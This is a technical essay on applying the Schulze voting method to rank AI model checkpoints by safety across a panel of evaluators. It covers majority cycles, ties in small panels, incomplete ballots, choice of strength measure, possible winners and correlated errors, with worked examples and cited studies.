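Two out of three metrics favour GPT-4 over Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 over GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 over GPT-4, which forms a cycle. Gordienko and colleagues found at least one such cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects. However, a subject counted if any three of six metrics produced a cycle among any three of 22 models, which allows about 30,000 combinations per subject.

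The picture changed when Gordienko and colleagues tested fixed sets of three to nine models with three to six metrics. The majority produced a consistent order in 93.65% of 198,702 cases, compared with 66.64% for random rankings. This figure probably makes circles look too rare, because four of the six metrics in this test were slightly different ways of measuring accuracy. With three metrics at a time, the mix made a large difference:

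| Metrics | Cases with a consistent majority order |
|---|---|
| Three for accuracy | 100.00% |
| Two for accuracy, one for efficiency | 99.94% |
| One for accuracy, two for efficiency | 80.84% |

Cycles were also more common when more models were compared. With three metrics, the majority order was consistent in 98% of cases with three models but only 80% of cases with nine.

Cycles were even more common in OpenML, a collection of machine-learning tests. Gordienko and colleagues ranked seven prediction programs by accuracy, training time and running time, and got a complete order on only 40 of 80 datasets. On 21 of the other 40, one program still beat every other (a Condorcet winner), so the cycle affected only the lower places. A panel that needs only the best checkpoint can ignore such a cycle, because the Schulze method always ranks a Condorcet winner first.

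*Measurement Risk in Supervised Financial NLP* (Chang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found no majority cycles. Four models classified 253 replies that Japanese companies gave to investors by how firmly each company committed itself. Each combination of five sets of instructions, three randomness settings and three metrics counted as one voter, for a total of 45. Claude Sonnet 4.6 won between 67% and 82% of the votes against each rival, and the closest pair of models split the votes 60 to 40.

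A cycle was unlikely in that study. One model beat all the others, so only the remaining three could have formed a cycle. Many of the 45 votes also came from the same answers scored in different ways. Chang and colleagues accept that cycles are more likely with larger and more varied sets of models, so their result doesn't contradict the higher rates reported elsewhere.

None of these studies measured cycles among human safety raters or organisations that rank checkpoints by safety. A panel whose members test for different dangers resembles the mixed metrics more than the near-identical ones, and successive checkpoints of one model may be as similar as the systems in *Close and Sort*. Both are reasons to expect some cycles, but a panel can only learn its own rate by collecting ballots and counting the cycles in them.

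### Noise or real disagreement

Liu, Zhang and colleagues treat cycles mainly as a sign of random error because their model assumes that the answers have a true order. Under that assumption, every cycle must contain at least one mistake. The assumption is reasonable for a judge that applies one standard to four answers, but it doesn't fit the cycle on formal logic, where one model was more accurate, another was faster and the third was more concise.

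Chance can create a cycle even when the criteria differ. Gordienko and colleagues started with cases where accuracy, time and length gave a consistent order. They resampled the exam questions 10,000 times for each subject and recalculated all three metrics. On average, 5.6% of the samples no longer gave a consistent order.

Pokharel and colleagues found that the share of circular triples stayed the same as the list grew, and they argue from this that their judges' errors don't behave like ordinary noise. If a judge mostly confused cases that are close together, they would expect the share to shrink. But they made their shorter lists by drawing cases at random from the longer ones, which leaves the expected share unchanged for any judge, so the result doesn't show what caused the circular triples.

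A more direct test would be for each evaluator to test the same checkpoints again with new prompts, without looking at its first result, and cast a second ballot. Three evaluators who rank three checkpoints at random form a cycle about 6% of the time, and a cycle in a particular direction about 3% of the time. Getting the same cycle again would therefore be good evidence of a stable cause. Failing to get it again would be weaker evidence against one, because a real cycle with narrow majorities can also disappear in a second round.

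The panel should also compare each evaluator's two ballots. If an institute votes ABC in the first round and BAC in the second, its order of A and B is unreliable, and it could test those two checkpoints further or rank them as tied. If every evaluator repeats its ballot exactly, measurement error within each evaluator is unlikely to explain the circle.

A cycle that reappears in a second round of judging can still come from a consistent error, such as an AI judge's bias towards long answers. The evaluators should therefore change something between rounds, for example by reversing the order of the answers, rewording the judge's instructions or switching to another judge. A cycle that survives these changes is more likely to reflect what the evaluators value, although all the judges may share the same error.

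If the cycle is due to noise, the panel should run more tests, starting with the pair of models that has the narrowest majority. If there is no time, overruling weak majorities makes sense because they are the most likely to be wrong.

If the disagreement is real, any order the panel publishes will overrule a majority that made no mistake. The panel should tell whoever decides on the release which majority it overruled and which dangers those evaluators were testing for. The decision-maker can then judge whether one danger should count for more than the others, which can't be determined from the ballots.

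## Does the method break the deadlock in a panel of three to nine evaluators?

With only three checkpoints, the Schulze method breaks a majority cycle by discarding its weakest majority. This works only if one majority is weaker than the other two.

In a large electorate, one majority in a cycle is nearly always weaker than the others. *Stable Voting* (Holliday and Pacuit, 2021) describes a cycle in a 2007 city council election in Glasgow. Stephen Dornan beat John Flanagan by 602 votes, Flanagan beat Allison Hunter by 86, and Hunter beat Dornan by 21. Hunter's win is the weakest, and overruling it puts Dornan first. In a panel of seven evaluators, a majority can only be 4, 5, 6 or 7, so two or three majorities in a cycle are often tied for weakest, and the method then returns a tie.

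### Which cycles a small panel can produce

Suppose that n evaluators each rank A, B and C without ties, and that n is odd. Take the cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The ballots ABC, BCA and CAB each agree with two of these three links. The ballots ACB, BAC and CBA each agree with one. No ranking can agree with all three. The three supports therefore have a limited sum:

N[A,B] + N[B,C] + N[C,A] ≤ 2n

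Each support must also be a majority, so it is at least (n + 1)/2. Together, these two limits leave very few possibilities:

| Evaluators | Supports in the cycle | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2, 2, 2 | three-way tie |
| 5 | 3, 3, 3 | three-way tie |
| 5 | 4, 3, 3 | two-way tie for first |
| 7 | 4, 4, 4 | three-way tie |
| 7 | 5, 4, 4 or 6, 4, 4 | two-way tie for first |
| 7 | 5, 5, 4 | single winner |

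If two evaluators rank three checkpoints ABC, two rank them CAB and one ranks them BCA, then four prefer A to B, three prefer B to C and three prefer C to A. A beats B because its strongest path to B has strength 4 and the strongest path back has strength 3. C ties with both A and B because the strongest paths in each direction have strength 3. No checkpoint beats A or C, so they tie for first.

For a single winner, the weakest link needs a support of at least (n + 1)/2 and the other two at least (n + 3)/2. The sum is then at least (3n + 7)/2, which fits within 2n only if n is 7 or more. Seven is therefore the smallest odd panel that can settle a cycle of three checkpoints, and it can do so in only one way, apart from renaming the checkpoints:

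| Number of evaluators | Ballot |
|---|---|
| 3 | ABC |
| 2 | BCA |
| 2 | CAB |

In a panel of seven evaluators, model A beats B by 5 to 2, B beats C by 5 to 2, and C beats A by 4 to 3. The path from A to C through B has a strength of 5, while the strongest path from C to A is the direct link, with a strength of 4. A also beats B, and B beats C, by path strengths of 5 to 4. The Schulze method therefore ranks the models A, B, C, which overrules the four evaluators who prefer C to A.

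One evaluator's vote can change this result. If someone who voted ABC had voted BAC, A and B would tie for first. If the same evaluator had voted BCA, A would drop from first place to last, and the order would be B, C, A.

### How often random ballots end in a tie

The usual benchmark assumes that each voter independently chooses a ranking, with every possible ranking equally likely. *An Analysis of Random Elections with Large Numbers of Voters* (Harrison-Trainor, 2020) lists the probabilities of a Condorcet winner under this assumption. With three checkpoints and an odd number of evaluators, there is a cycle whenever there is no Condorcet winner.

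Seven evaluators can cast 6⁷ = 279,936 combinations of ballots. Of these, 10,500 produce the cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and another 10,500 produce the opposite cycle. The 10,500 in each direction divide as follows:

| Supports | Combinations | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4 | 5,040 | three-way tie |
| 5, 4, 4 | 4,410 | two-way tie |
| 6, 4, 4 | 420 | two-way tie |
| 5, 5, 4 | 630 | single winner |

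The last row is easy to check. There are 7!/(3! × 2! × 2!) = 210 ways to hand out three ballots of one kind and two of each of the others. Any of the three links can be the weakest, which gives 3 × 210 = 630. So the method names a single winner in 6% of the cycles. The same count for other odd panels gives:

| Evaluators | Chance of a cycle | Cycles with a single winner | Cycles with a two-way tie | Cycles with a three-way tie |
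|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.6% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 5 | 6.9% | 0% | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| 7 | 7.5% | 6.0% | 46.0% | 48.0% |
| 9 | 7.8% | 12.5% | 50.5% | 37.0% |

A panel that picked the Condorcet winner, and declared a deadlock when no Condorcet winner existed, would do almost as well as one using the Schulze method. With random ballots, the Schulze method finds a winner that this simpler rule would miss in about one in 222 panels of seven evaluators and about one in 103 panels of nine.

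These figures are a benchmark based on random ballots. Evaluators who mostly agree will produce fewer cycles. Holliday and Pacuit report that all 149 American ranked-choice elections for which they could check the ballots had a Condorcet winner. But other patterns of voting can make a Condorcet winner much less likely than random ballots do, according to *On the probability of a Condorcet winner* (2022).

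Suppose seven evaluators belong to three schools of thought, so that each votes only ABC, BCA or CAB, with equal probability. The chance of a cycle rises from 7.5% to 48%, and the Schulze method finds a single winner in 60% of those cycles. A panel can't know which pattern it resembles until it collects ballots, and researchers have measured cycle rates for AI judges from zero to more than a third.

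### Why an even number of evaluators is worse

A panel with an even number of evaluators can split equally on a pair of checkpoints. With random ballots, four evaluators split 2 to 2 on a given pair 37.5% of the time, and eight split 4 to 4 about 27% of the time. An odd number of evaluators cannot split equally if each one ranks every checkpoint without ties.

*Probability of a Condorcet Winner for Large Electorates* (2025) charts the chance of a Condorcet winner against the number of voters and shows a sawtooth pattern, which arises because the number alternates between odd and even. The Schulze method smooths this pattern only slightly. If evaluators split equally between A and B, the path A → C → B puts A ahead when A beats C and C beats B, but no path separates A and B when both beat C.

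Counting every combination of ballots for three checkpoints gives the chance that the Schulze method fails to name a single winner:

| Evaluators | Chance of a tie for first |
|---|---|
| 3 | 5.6% |
| 4 | 50.0% |
| 5 | 6.9% |
| 6 | 41.4% |
| 7 | 7.1% |
| 8 | 36.2% |
| 9 | 6.8% |

Adding a fourth evaluator to a panel of three for extra confidence therefore raises the risk of a tie from about one in eighteen to one in two. An even panel also has to be larger to settle a cycle of three checkpoints, because its smallest majority is n/2 + 1. By the same calculation as before, it needs at least ten evaluators.

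### More than three checkpoints

The Schulze method can sometimes resolve a cycle among four checkpoints with five evaluators. Suppose two evaluators rank the checkpoints ABCD and the other three rank them BCDA, CDAB and DABC. A beats B, B beats C and C beats D, each by 4 to 1, while D beats A by only 3 to 2. The Schulze order is A, B, C, D.

With three evaluators, the Schulze method names a single winner only when there is a Condorcet winner, so it can't settle a cycle for first place, however many checkpoints they rank. If X were the single winner without being a Condorcet winner, some checkpoint Y would beat X with a support of at least 2. X would then need a path to Y with a strength of 3, so all three evaluators would have to agree with every link on it. But then each of them would rank X above Y, which contradicts Y's win.

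Harrison-Trainor's figures therefore also give the chance of a tie for first in a panel of three. With random ballots, this chance rises from 5.6% for three checkpoints to 11% for four, 16% for five and 27% for eight. A small panel can reduce the risk by dropping weak candidates before the vote, such as any checkpoint that fails a basic test.

### What resolvability guarantees

Voting theorists use "resolvability" for two different properties, as *How Likely Are Large Elections Tied?* (2020) explains. The Schulze method has both, but neither prevents ties in a small panel.

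Schulze calls the first property decisiveness and proves that the share of ballot combinations without a single winner approaches zero as the number of voters grows. A tie for first place requires equal links, which become rare as voters are added. *The River Method* (2025) also notes that equal margins are rare "with sufficiently many voters".

With nine evaluators, a majority can take only five values, from 5 to 9. Four checkpoints form six pairs, so at least two pairs must have equally strong results. The Schulze method guarantees a single winner if all the strengths differ, but the panel can never rely on that guarantee here, even though equal strengths don't always cause a tie for first place.

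The second property, which Schulze calls resolvability, is that when several checkpoints tie for first, a suitable extra ballot can make any one of them the sole winner. For example, the ballots ABC, BCA and CAB produce a three-way tie. Adding a fourth ballot of ABC makes A the winner, because A then beats B and B beats C, both by 3 to 1, while A and C split 2 to 2. Similarly, adding BCA instead makes B win, and adding CAB makes C win.

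But only three of the six possible fourth ballots settle the tie, while the other three reduce it to two checkpoints. For example, if the fourth evaluator votes ACB, A and C still tie for first. Schulze proves that a suitable ballot exists, but not that any evaluator would honestly cast it. When a fourth ballot settles this tie, the winner is always that evaluator's first choice, so one evaluator has in effect decided the result.

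### What a panel can do with a tie

The simplest choice is to report the tie. A two-way tie still helps the decision-maker by narrowing the candidates for first place from three to two. But someone else must then choose between them, or the release must wait.

It may be possible to break some ties by first using more of the information in the ballots. This can't work for the three-way tie from ABC, BCA and CAB, and *An Axiomatic Theory of Tie-Breaking* (Feys, 2026) proves the same for any tie in which the available information is perfectly symmetric between the options, but not all ties are symmetric.

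*Most Equitable Voting Rules* (Xia, 2022) cites a theorem by the economist Hervé Moulin on rules that treat all voters alike, treat all options alike and always name one winner. Such a rule is impossible exactly when the number of options is a sum of one or more divisors of the number of voters, not counting 1. With three checkpoints, it is impossible for panels of three and nine, since 3 divides both. Panels of five and seven could have such a rule, so some of the Schulze method's ties in those panels are avoidable.

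The Borda count gives two points for a first place and one for a second. In the panel of five, it breaks the tie between A and C, with six points for A and five for C. A panel could adopt it in advance as a tie-breaker. It doesn't help when the supports are 3, 3 and 3, because all three checkpoints get five points. Some fair rule could still separate them, but it would have to depend on details of the ballots that may have nothing to do with safety.

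Another option is to draw a ballot at random, which treats the evaluators equally and gives nobody a result to plan for. Schulze's version puts the evaluators in a random order and uses the first one's ballot to separate links of equal strength. A link that the ballot agrees with ranks above one that it disagrees with. If the ballot agrees with both, the next evaluator's ballot decides.

The exact draw procedure affects the odds. In the panel of five, the links B over C and C over A are equally strong. Drawing an ABC ballot favours B over C and makes A the winner, while drawing a CAB ballot favours C over A and makes C the winner. The BCA ballot agrees with both links, so it decides nothing. There are two ABC and two CAB ballots, so A and C have equal chances. Under the ICANN council's simpler draw, the BCA ballot also counts for C, whose chance rises to three in five. A panel that uses a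 draw should write down the full procedure beforehand.

Schulze warns that people may not accept a winner chosen by chance, and that the losing side of a referendum would immediately ask for another vote. A developer would have similar trouble explaining to a regulator that it released a particular checkpoint because of a random draw.

Adding evaluators is slower and more expensive, but it can bring new evidence if they don't repeat the existing evaluators' errors. Adding two is better than adding one because it keeps the panel odd. If two evaluators with random ballots join the panel that voted ABC, BCA and CAB, 24 of the 36 possible combinations produce a Condorcet winner. In the other 12, the cycle continues and the top is still tied. The panel should choose its reserve evaluators before the first count, because someone who chose them after seeing the tie could use that choice to decide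 the winner.

A second round of ballots, which helps to tell noise from real disagreement, can also break a tie. If the evaluators who voted ABC, BCA and CAB all repeat their votes, the support for each majority doubles from 2 to 4 and the tie remains. But if the evaluator who voted CAB votes ACB the second time, A beats B and B beats C by 4 to 2 across both rounds, while A and C split 3 to 3, so A wins. This is a sensible way to break the tie, because C's majority over A depended on an evaluator who couldn't reliably tell them apart. The panel should still report the six ballots as the judgement of only three evaluators. It should also fix the number of rounds in advance, so that nobody can stop when a favourite is ahead.

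Finally, the panel can choose a voter or an ordered list of the options beforehand to break ties. Xia describes both methods. In fixed-voter tie-breaking, one voter's ranking decides, which is quick but gives that evaluator extra power. In a panel of three, that person's first choice wins whenever there is a cycle of three checkpoints. In agenda tie-breaking, the list decides. Whoever writes it can favour a checkpoint, but it can also take into account relevant facts missing from the ballots. For example, it could put a checkpoint that has been in use for months without serious incidents ahead of new ones. If a decision can't wait for more tests, such a default is easier to defend than a random draw.

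## What happens when evaluators leave checkpoints unranked?

Testing every checkpoint takes time and money, so some evaluators will return truncated ballots that leave some checkpoints unranked. The Schulze method accepts these ballots. Schulze's convention treats unranked checkpoints as tied with each other and below every ranked one. Election researchers commonly make the same assumption. For example, *Controlling Borda Elections by Adding or Deleting either Votes or Candidates* (2024) defines a "top-truncated" vote as a ranking of some candidates with all the others tied below them.

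Placing unranked candidates below all ranked ones makes sense in an election, where someone who ranks three of twenty candidates probably likes those three best. It can go wrong in a safety panel, where an evaluator may leave out a checkpoint it never saw.

### Why a checkpoint might be missing from a ballot

| Reason for the gap | What the evaluator knows | Does the convention fit? |
|---|---|---|
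| Judged unacceptable | The checkpoint is worse than every ranked one | Yes |
| Judged equal | The unranked checkpoints are about as good as each other | Only if they are also worse than every ranked one |
| Not tested | Nothing, because time or money ran out | No |
| No access | Nothing, because the developer didn't provide the checkpoint | No |

An outside laboratory that receives only checkpoint A can rank only A. By convention, unranked checkpoints count as below ranked ones, so the laboratory's ballot adds one to A's support against every other checkpoint, even if the laboratory found A alarming. New checkpoints are disadvantaged most, because the fewest evaluators have had time to test them. An evaluator could also leave checkpoints out on purpose to help a favourite.

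Researchers who study AI judges can often avoid gaps in the rankings, because showing a judge one more answer takes little extra work. In *LLMs Judge Themselves*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had six AI models answer the same questions, and each model then ranked all six answers, including its own. A panel can't easily demand a complete ranking from an institute that needs weeks to test each checkpoint.

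### The same ballots, two different winners

Suppose 11 evaluators vote on three checkpoints:

| Number of evaluators | Ballot |
|---|---|
| 4 | A (B and C unranked) |
| 5 | BCA |
| 2 | CAB |

The four evaluators who ranked only A add to A's support against B and C, but they have no effect on the comparison of B with C. A beats B by 6 to 5, B beats C by 5 to 2, and C beats A by 7 to 4. This is a majority cycle, so the result depends on which majority is weakest. Schulze defines four ways to measure the strength of a link:

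- **Margin** is support minus opposition.
- **Ratio** is support divided by opposition. A link with no opposition is stronger than any link with some.
- **Winning votes** rates a majority win by its support, and uses opposition only to separate equals.
- **Losing votes** rates a majority win by its opposition, where less is stronger, and uses support only to separate equals.

Under all four, any majority win is stronger than a tie, and a tie is stronger than any defeat. The measures disagree about the 11 ballots:

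| Link | Margin | Ratio | Winning votes | Losing votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B (6 to 5) | 1 | 1.20 | 6 | 5 |
| B over C (5 to 2) | 3 | 2.50 | 5 | 2 |
| C over A (7 to 4) | 3 | 1.75 | 7 | 4 |
| Weakest link | A over B | A over B | B over C | A over B |
| Schulze order | B, C, A | B, C, A | C, A, B | B, C, A |

The four measures would agree if every ballot were complete, but here 11 evaluators express a preference between A and B, and only seven between B and C. The panel must therefore decide whether 5 to 2 is a stronger result than 6 to 5.

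The number of places on the ballot form can change the result. If the form had room for only one checkpoint, four ballots would list A, five would list B and two would list C. B would beat A by 5 to 4 and C by 5 to 2, so it would win under every measure. With room for two checkpoints, the cycle would return, and C would win when measured by winning votes.

Other voting rules have this problem too. *Ballot Length in Instant Runoff Voting* (2022) proves that changing only the number of places voters may fill can produce up to k − 1 different winners in an instant-runoff election with k candidates. With four candidates, 24 ballots are enough to produce three different winners. A panel should therefore fix both the ballot length and the measure before anyone votes.

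### Margins or winning votes?

Users of the Schulze method haven't settled on one measure. Debian's constitution uses winning votes. Schulze calls margin and ratio the most intuitive measures, and his model election rules use margins.

The case for winning votes is that a panel should overrule as few evaluators as possible. Dropping B's win over C overrules five evaluators, and dropping A's win over B overrules six.

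The case for margins is that they measure evidence. Suppose one checkpoint in each pair really is safer, and each evaluator who compares the two picks the safer one with probability p, independently of the others. If either order was equally likely beforehand, the odds that the majority is right are

odds = ( p / (1 − p) )^(support − opposition)

Because the exponent is the margin, a p of 0.6 gives odds of about 3.4 to 1 that B is safer than C, but only 1.5 to 1 that A is safer than B. A panel that wants to drop the majority most likely to be wrong should therefore drop A's win over B, even though more evaluators support it. The argument is weaker if the evaluators care about different dangers.

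Under winning votes, a small change to one ballot can also change the winner. Suppose one of the two evaluators who voted CAB could not tell A and B apart and ranked only C. That ballot still puts C above both rivals, but C loses first place to B. A and B are now tied 5 to 5, so the link from A to B, which used to count as stronger than B's win over C, is now weaker than any win. Under margins, the same change only lowers that link from 1 to 0, and B stays first.

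Adding two exactly opposite ballots can also change the result under winning votes. Suppose two more evaluators join the original 11. One ranks A and B equal, with C below them, and the other ranks C first, with A and B equal below it. B's win over C grows to 6 to 3, which gives it the same support as A's 6-to-5 win over B but less opposition. A's win over B becomes the weakest link, and first place moves from C to B. This can't happen under margins, where Schulze proves that a ballot and its reverse always cancel out, a property he calls reversal cancellation.

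However, margins can produce a winner that very few evaluators ranked at all. The mathematician Douglas Woodall (1994), in *Properties of Preferential Election Rules*, proposed a test for this, now known as Woodall's plurality criterion. If the number of voters who rank X at all is smaller than the number who put Y first, X should not win. Schulze's formal version counts a ballot for X only if it puts X above at least one other candidate. The criterion doesn't rule out any checkpoint in the panel of 11, but it does in this panel of 14:

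| Number of evaluators | Ballot |
|---|---|
| 5 | AB (C unranked) |
| 3 | B (A and C unranked) |
| 6 | C (A and B unranked) |

A beats B by 5 to 3, B beats C by 8 to 6, and C beats A by 6 to 5. C's win over A has the smallest margin, so when the method measures wins by margin, it drops that one and A wins. Only five evaluators rank A, but six put C first, so A's win violates the plurality criterion. If leaving a checkpoint unranked means the evaluator found it unacceptable, the panel has chosen a checkpoint that nine of its 14 members rejected.

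A also comes first under the ratio measure. B, which eight evaluators ranked, comes first under winning votes, and C comes first under losing votes. Schulze proves that winning votes and losing votes always satisfy the plurality criterion.

Woodall also described a property that favours margins, called symmetric completion, which requires a truncated ballot to have the same effect as an equal mix of all complete ballots consistent with it. Each ballot that ranks only A would count as half a ballot for ABC and half for ACB. In the panel of 11, this adds two votes to each side of the comparison between B and C, so B wins 7 to 4. The margin is still 3, so the result under margins doesn't change. But every pair now has 11 votes, so all four measures put B first. Winning votes put C first before the completion, so it lacks this property.

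No measure can satisfy both of Woodall's properties, symmetric completion and the plurality criterion. Symmetric completion requires the same result as the completed ballots would give, and on those ballots every reasonable measure agrees with margins. In the panel of 14, that result is A, which violates the plurality criterion. Such conflicts are common among voting rules, and *Monotonicity and Single-Seat Election Rules* (Woodall, 1996) presents several theorems about properties that no rule can combine.

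The better measure therefore depends on why evaluators leave checkpoints unranked. If they leave out checkpoints they consider unacceptable, the plurality criterion is sensible, and winning votes satisfies it. If they leave out checkpoints they couldn't tell apart, symmetric completion is more reasonable, which favors margins. Neither measure helps when evaluators leave out checkpoints they never tested, because both still count those ballots as votes against the untested checkpoints.

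### When a gap means "not tested"

The four evaluators who ranked only A could have had several reasons. The table shows how each one would change the result:

| What the four evaluators think | A and B | B and C | C and A | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B and C are equally bad, and worse than A | A wins 6–5 | B wins 5–2 | C wins 7–4 | B or C first, depending on the measure |
| A is best, then B, then C | A wins 6–5 | B wins 9–2 | C wins 7–4 | B first under every measure |
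| A is best, then C, then B | A wins 6–5 | C wins 6–5 | C wins 7–4 | C beats both rivals |
| They tested only A | B wins 5–2 | B wins 5–2 | C wins 7–0 | B beats both rivals |

In the last row, the panel leaves out the four ballots from evaluators who tested only one checkpoint, because those evaluators made no comparison. This removes the cycle, which existed only because the convention counted four missing tests as votes for A over B.

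The simplest remedy is to let evaluators mark a checkpoint as "not tested". This takes little effort and requires no guesses about what an evaluator would have found, but the panel has to trust evaluators to use the mark honestly. Evaluators should also rank the checkpoints they reject, so that nobody mistakes a rejection for a missing test. *Campaigns for Lazy Voters* (Baumeister, Faliszewski and colleagues, 2012) studies ballots on which voters rank some of their top candidates and possibly some of their bottom ones, with the rest tied in between. An evaluator could use such a ballot to name the worst checkpoints without ranking the middling ones. Untested checkpoints should still be marked separately, because placing a checkpoint in the middle is also a judgement.

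If evaluators mark the checkpoints they haven't tested, the panel can count only the pairs that each evaluator has tested. An evaluator who tested A and B but not C then affects only the link between A and B. The Schulze method still produces an order without cycles, because the proof depends only on the strengths of the links, not on how many evaluators contributed to each.

The choice of measure matters even more here, since some pairs may have many more comparisons than others. Under ratio and losing votes, a 1-to-0 majority is stronger than a 10-to-1 majority. Under winning votes, a 6-to-5 majority is stronger than a 5-to-0 one. Margins avoids both results, so it is the best of the four measures when tests are missing. The panel could also require a minimum number of evaluators for each pair. Under all four measures, a pair that nobody has compared counts as a tie, just like a pair on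 which ten evaluators split 5 to 5. The panel should therefore publish the number of comparisons behind each link.

Counting only tested pairs also weakens the guarantee that a unanimous preference carries over into the collective order. Suppose each of seven evaluators can test only two checkpoints. Three prefer B to C, three prefer C to A, and one prefers A to B. The Schulze method ranks B first, C second and A third, even though the only evaluator who compared A with B preferred A.

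If all seven evaluators measure the same thing, the panel may be right to trust six indirect comparisons over one direct one. But if the first three tested resistance to jailbreaks and the next three tested honesty, the path from B to A joins two unrelated comparisons and is poor evidence that B is safer than A. Before relying on such a path, the panel should check that the evaluators behind its links tested for similar things.

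Another remedy is to fill each gap with an estimate. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform on which AI agents deliberate for their users. The platform inserts a new statement at the median rank of each agent's earlier ranking. In a version of his method that elects several winners, Schulze instead uses proportional completion, which splits an incomplete ballot among its possible completions in proportion to the other voters' views.

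In the panel of 11, five of the seven evaluators who compared B with C preferred B. Proportional completion would therefore count the four incomplete ballots as about 2.9 ballots for ABC and 1.1 for ACB. B would then beat C by about 7.9 to 3.1 and come first under every measure.

Filling gaps this way assumes that the missing evaluators would have judged like the others. That is a poor assumption for a panel that invited each evaluator because it tests for something the others don't. If the only biosecurity team on the panel hasn't tested C, the opinions of six cybersecurity teams are weak evidence of what the biosecurity team would find. Filling gaps also makes the panel look better informed than it is, since the new table has 11 votes on B and C when only seven evaluators compared them.

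Gao and colleagues conclude that rankings combined from several AI judges remain effective even when only sparse comparisons are available. This may not hold for a panel using the Schulze method, because they used other voting rules and their judges were AI models grading answers, not institutes testing checkpoints. The reason for the gaps also matters. The missing results should resemble the ones the panel has if evaluators drew their checkpoints at random, but probably won't if the developer held back the checkpoints it was least sure of.

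### Which checkpoints could still win?

A panel can work out the result for every possible way of completing the ballots instead of guessing the missing preferences. A checkpoint is a possible winner if it wins under at least one completion, and a necessary winner if it wins under all of them. *Spatial Voting with Incomplete Voter Information* (2023) notes that there may be no necessary winner.

Suppose first that the four evaluators in the panel of 11 did test B and C and found both worse than A, but didn't report which was better. Each ballot could then be ABC or ACB, which gives 16 combinations:

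| Number of the four who prefer B to C | Combinations | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | C wins |
| 1 | 4 | B and C tie for first |
| 2, 3 or 4 | 11 | B wins |

B and C are both possible winners, and A is not. There is no necessary winner, because C wins if all four evaluators prefer it to B.

If the four evaluators tested only A, each could have cast any of six ballots, which gives 6⁴ = 1,296 combinations. B wins in 1,183 of them and C in 81, and the two tie in the other 32. B therefore wins in 91% of the combinations, but that is its chance of winning only if every ranking is equally likely. Xia and Conitzer (2014), in *Determining Possible and Necessary Winners under Common Voting Rules Given Partial Orders*, distinguish finding possible winners from a related problem in which someone first assigns a probability to each vote. A panel that wants to report B's chance of winning would have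 to justify the probabilities it assigns.

The panel can often rule out a checkpoint without listing all the combinations. To check whether A could rank above C, it compares the weakest possible path from C to A with the strongest possible path from A to C. Seven evaluators have already ranked C above A, so the path from C to A has a strength of at least 7. Even if the other four all put A first, only 4 evaluators would rank A above C, and 6 would rank A above B. Every path from A starts with one of those two links, so none can be stronger than 6. C therefore ranks above A however the panel completes the ballots.

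This shortcut is useful because the number of combinations grows quickly. An evaluator who has ranked only three of six checkpoints could complete the ballot in 120 ways, and five such evaluators leave about 25 billion combinations. A program can also try combinations at random. If it finds one in which a checkpoint wins, that checkpoint is a possible winner, but failing to find one doesn't rule it out.

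In theory, the problem is manageable for a panel. Xia and Conitzer explain that if the number of candidates is fixed and all votes count equally, a computer can find the possible and necessary winners in time that grows only polynomially with the number of voters. This holds for any voting rule that is quick to calculate, including the Schulze method.

With an unlimited number of candidates, finding possible winners is NP-complete for many rules, so no known method is fast in every case. Xia and Conitzer prove this for ranked pairs, a close relative of the Schulze method, even when each ballot has only a few undecided pairs. For the Borda count, the problem is NP-complete even if voters have ranked both their top and bottom candidates, according to *Algorithmic Techniques for Necessary and Possible Winners* (2020).

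Research on manipulation answers part of the question for the Schulze method, which Xia and Conitzer's results don't cover. *Coalitional Manipulation for Schulze's Rule* (2013) gives a fast way to check whether a group of voters can make a particular candidate win. This is the same as asking whether the candidate can still win when the group's ballots are missing, so the Schulze method is easy to analyse when some evaluators have sent complete ballots and others have sent nothing. *Determining Winners in Elections with Absent Votes* (Han, Marian and Xia, 2024) shows that a similar question is NP-complete for three other rules, including instant-runoff voting, if voters may truncate their ballots.

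A panel can also use the list of possible winners to decide which tests to pay for next. In the panel of 11, A can't win, so the result depends on whether the four evaluators prefer B or C. The panel could ask two of them to compare B with C. If both prefer B, B wins whatever the other two think, and the panel can stop. If either prefers C, the panel needs to ask another evaluator.

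## What if the evaluators share the same errors?

The Schulze method doesn't require evaluators to be independent. It calculates path strengths from any set of ballots, and its order has no cycles even if one person filled in every ballot. But independence matters when a panel uses the order as evidence about which checkpoint is safer.

### What independent evaluators add

Condorcet, who discovered the paradox of circular majorities, also gave the classic argument for trusting a majority. Suppose one of two checkpoints really is safer, and each evaluator picks it with the same probability p, independently of the others. Condorcet's jury theorem states that if p is above one half, a majority becomes more accurate as the panel grows, and its accuracy approaches 100%. If p is below one half, a larger panel is more likely to be wrong. For five evaluators, the chance of a correct majority is

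10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

If five evaluators are each right with probability p = 0.7 and their errors are independent, their majority is right 84% of the time. With nine such evaluators, this rises to 90%. But if the five always vote alike, their majority is right only 70% of the time, the same as a single evaluator.

Unanimous agreement is also weaker evidence when evaluators copy one another. The odds formula from the case for margins gives odds of about 69 to 1 that five independent evaluators are right when they all prefer A to B. If four of them copy the fifth, the odds are 7 to 3.

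A similar result holds for whole rankings. Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah (2015), in *When Do Noisy Votes Reveal the Truth?*, start with the Mallows model, in which a voter compares every pair of options and gets each comparison right with probability p. If the comparisons form a cycle, the voter starts again. The probability of a ballot is then proportional to ((1 − p)/p)^d, where d is the number of pairs that the ballot puts in the wrong order. With three checkpoints and p = 0.7, the chance that the Schulze method returns exactly the true order is:

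| Evaluators | Independent ballots | Identical ballots |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 43% |
| 3 | 57% | 43% |
| 5 | 67% | 43% |

Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah prove that this accuracy keeps improving. The Schulze method is one of several rules that always return the majority order when the majorities form a complete order without cycles. To find the true order of m options with probability 1 − ε, any of these rules needs a number of ballots that grows only in proportion to ln(m/ε). No rule can achieve slower growth, although the Kemeny rule, which picks the order with the fewest disagreements, never needs more ballots than any other rule. The bound also depends on the evaluators' accuracy. It is proportional to 1/(2p − 1)², so it is four times as high for evaluators with p = 0.6 as for evaluators with p = 0.7.

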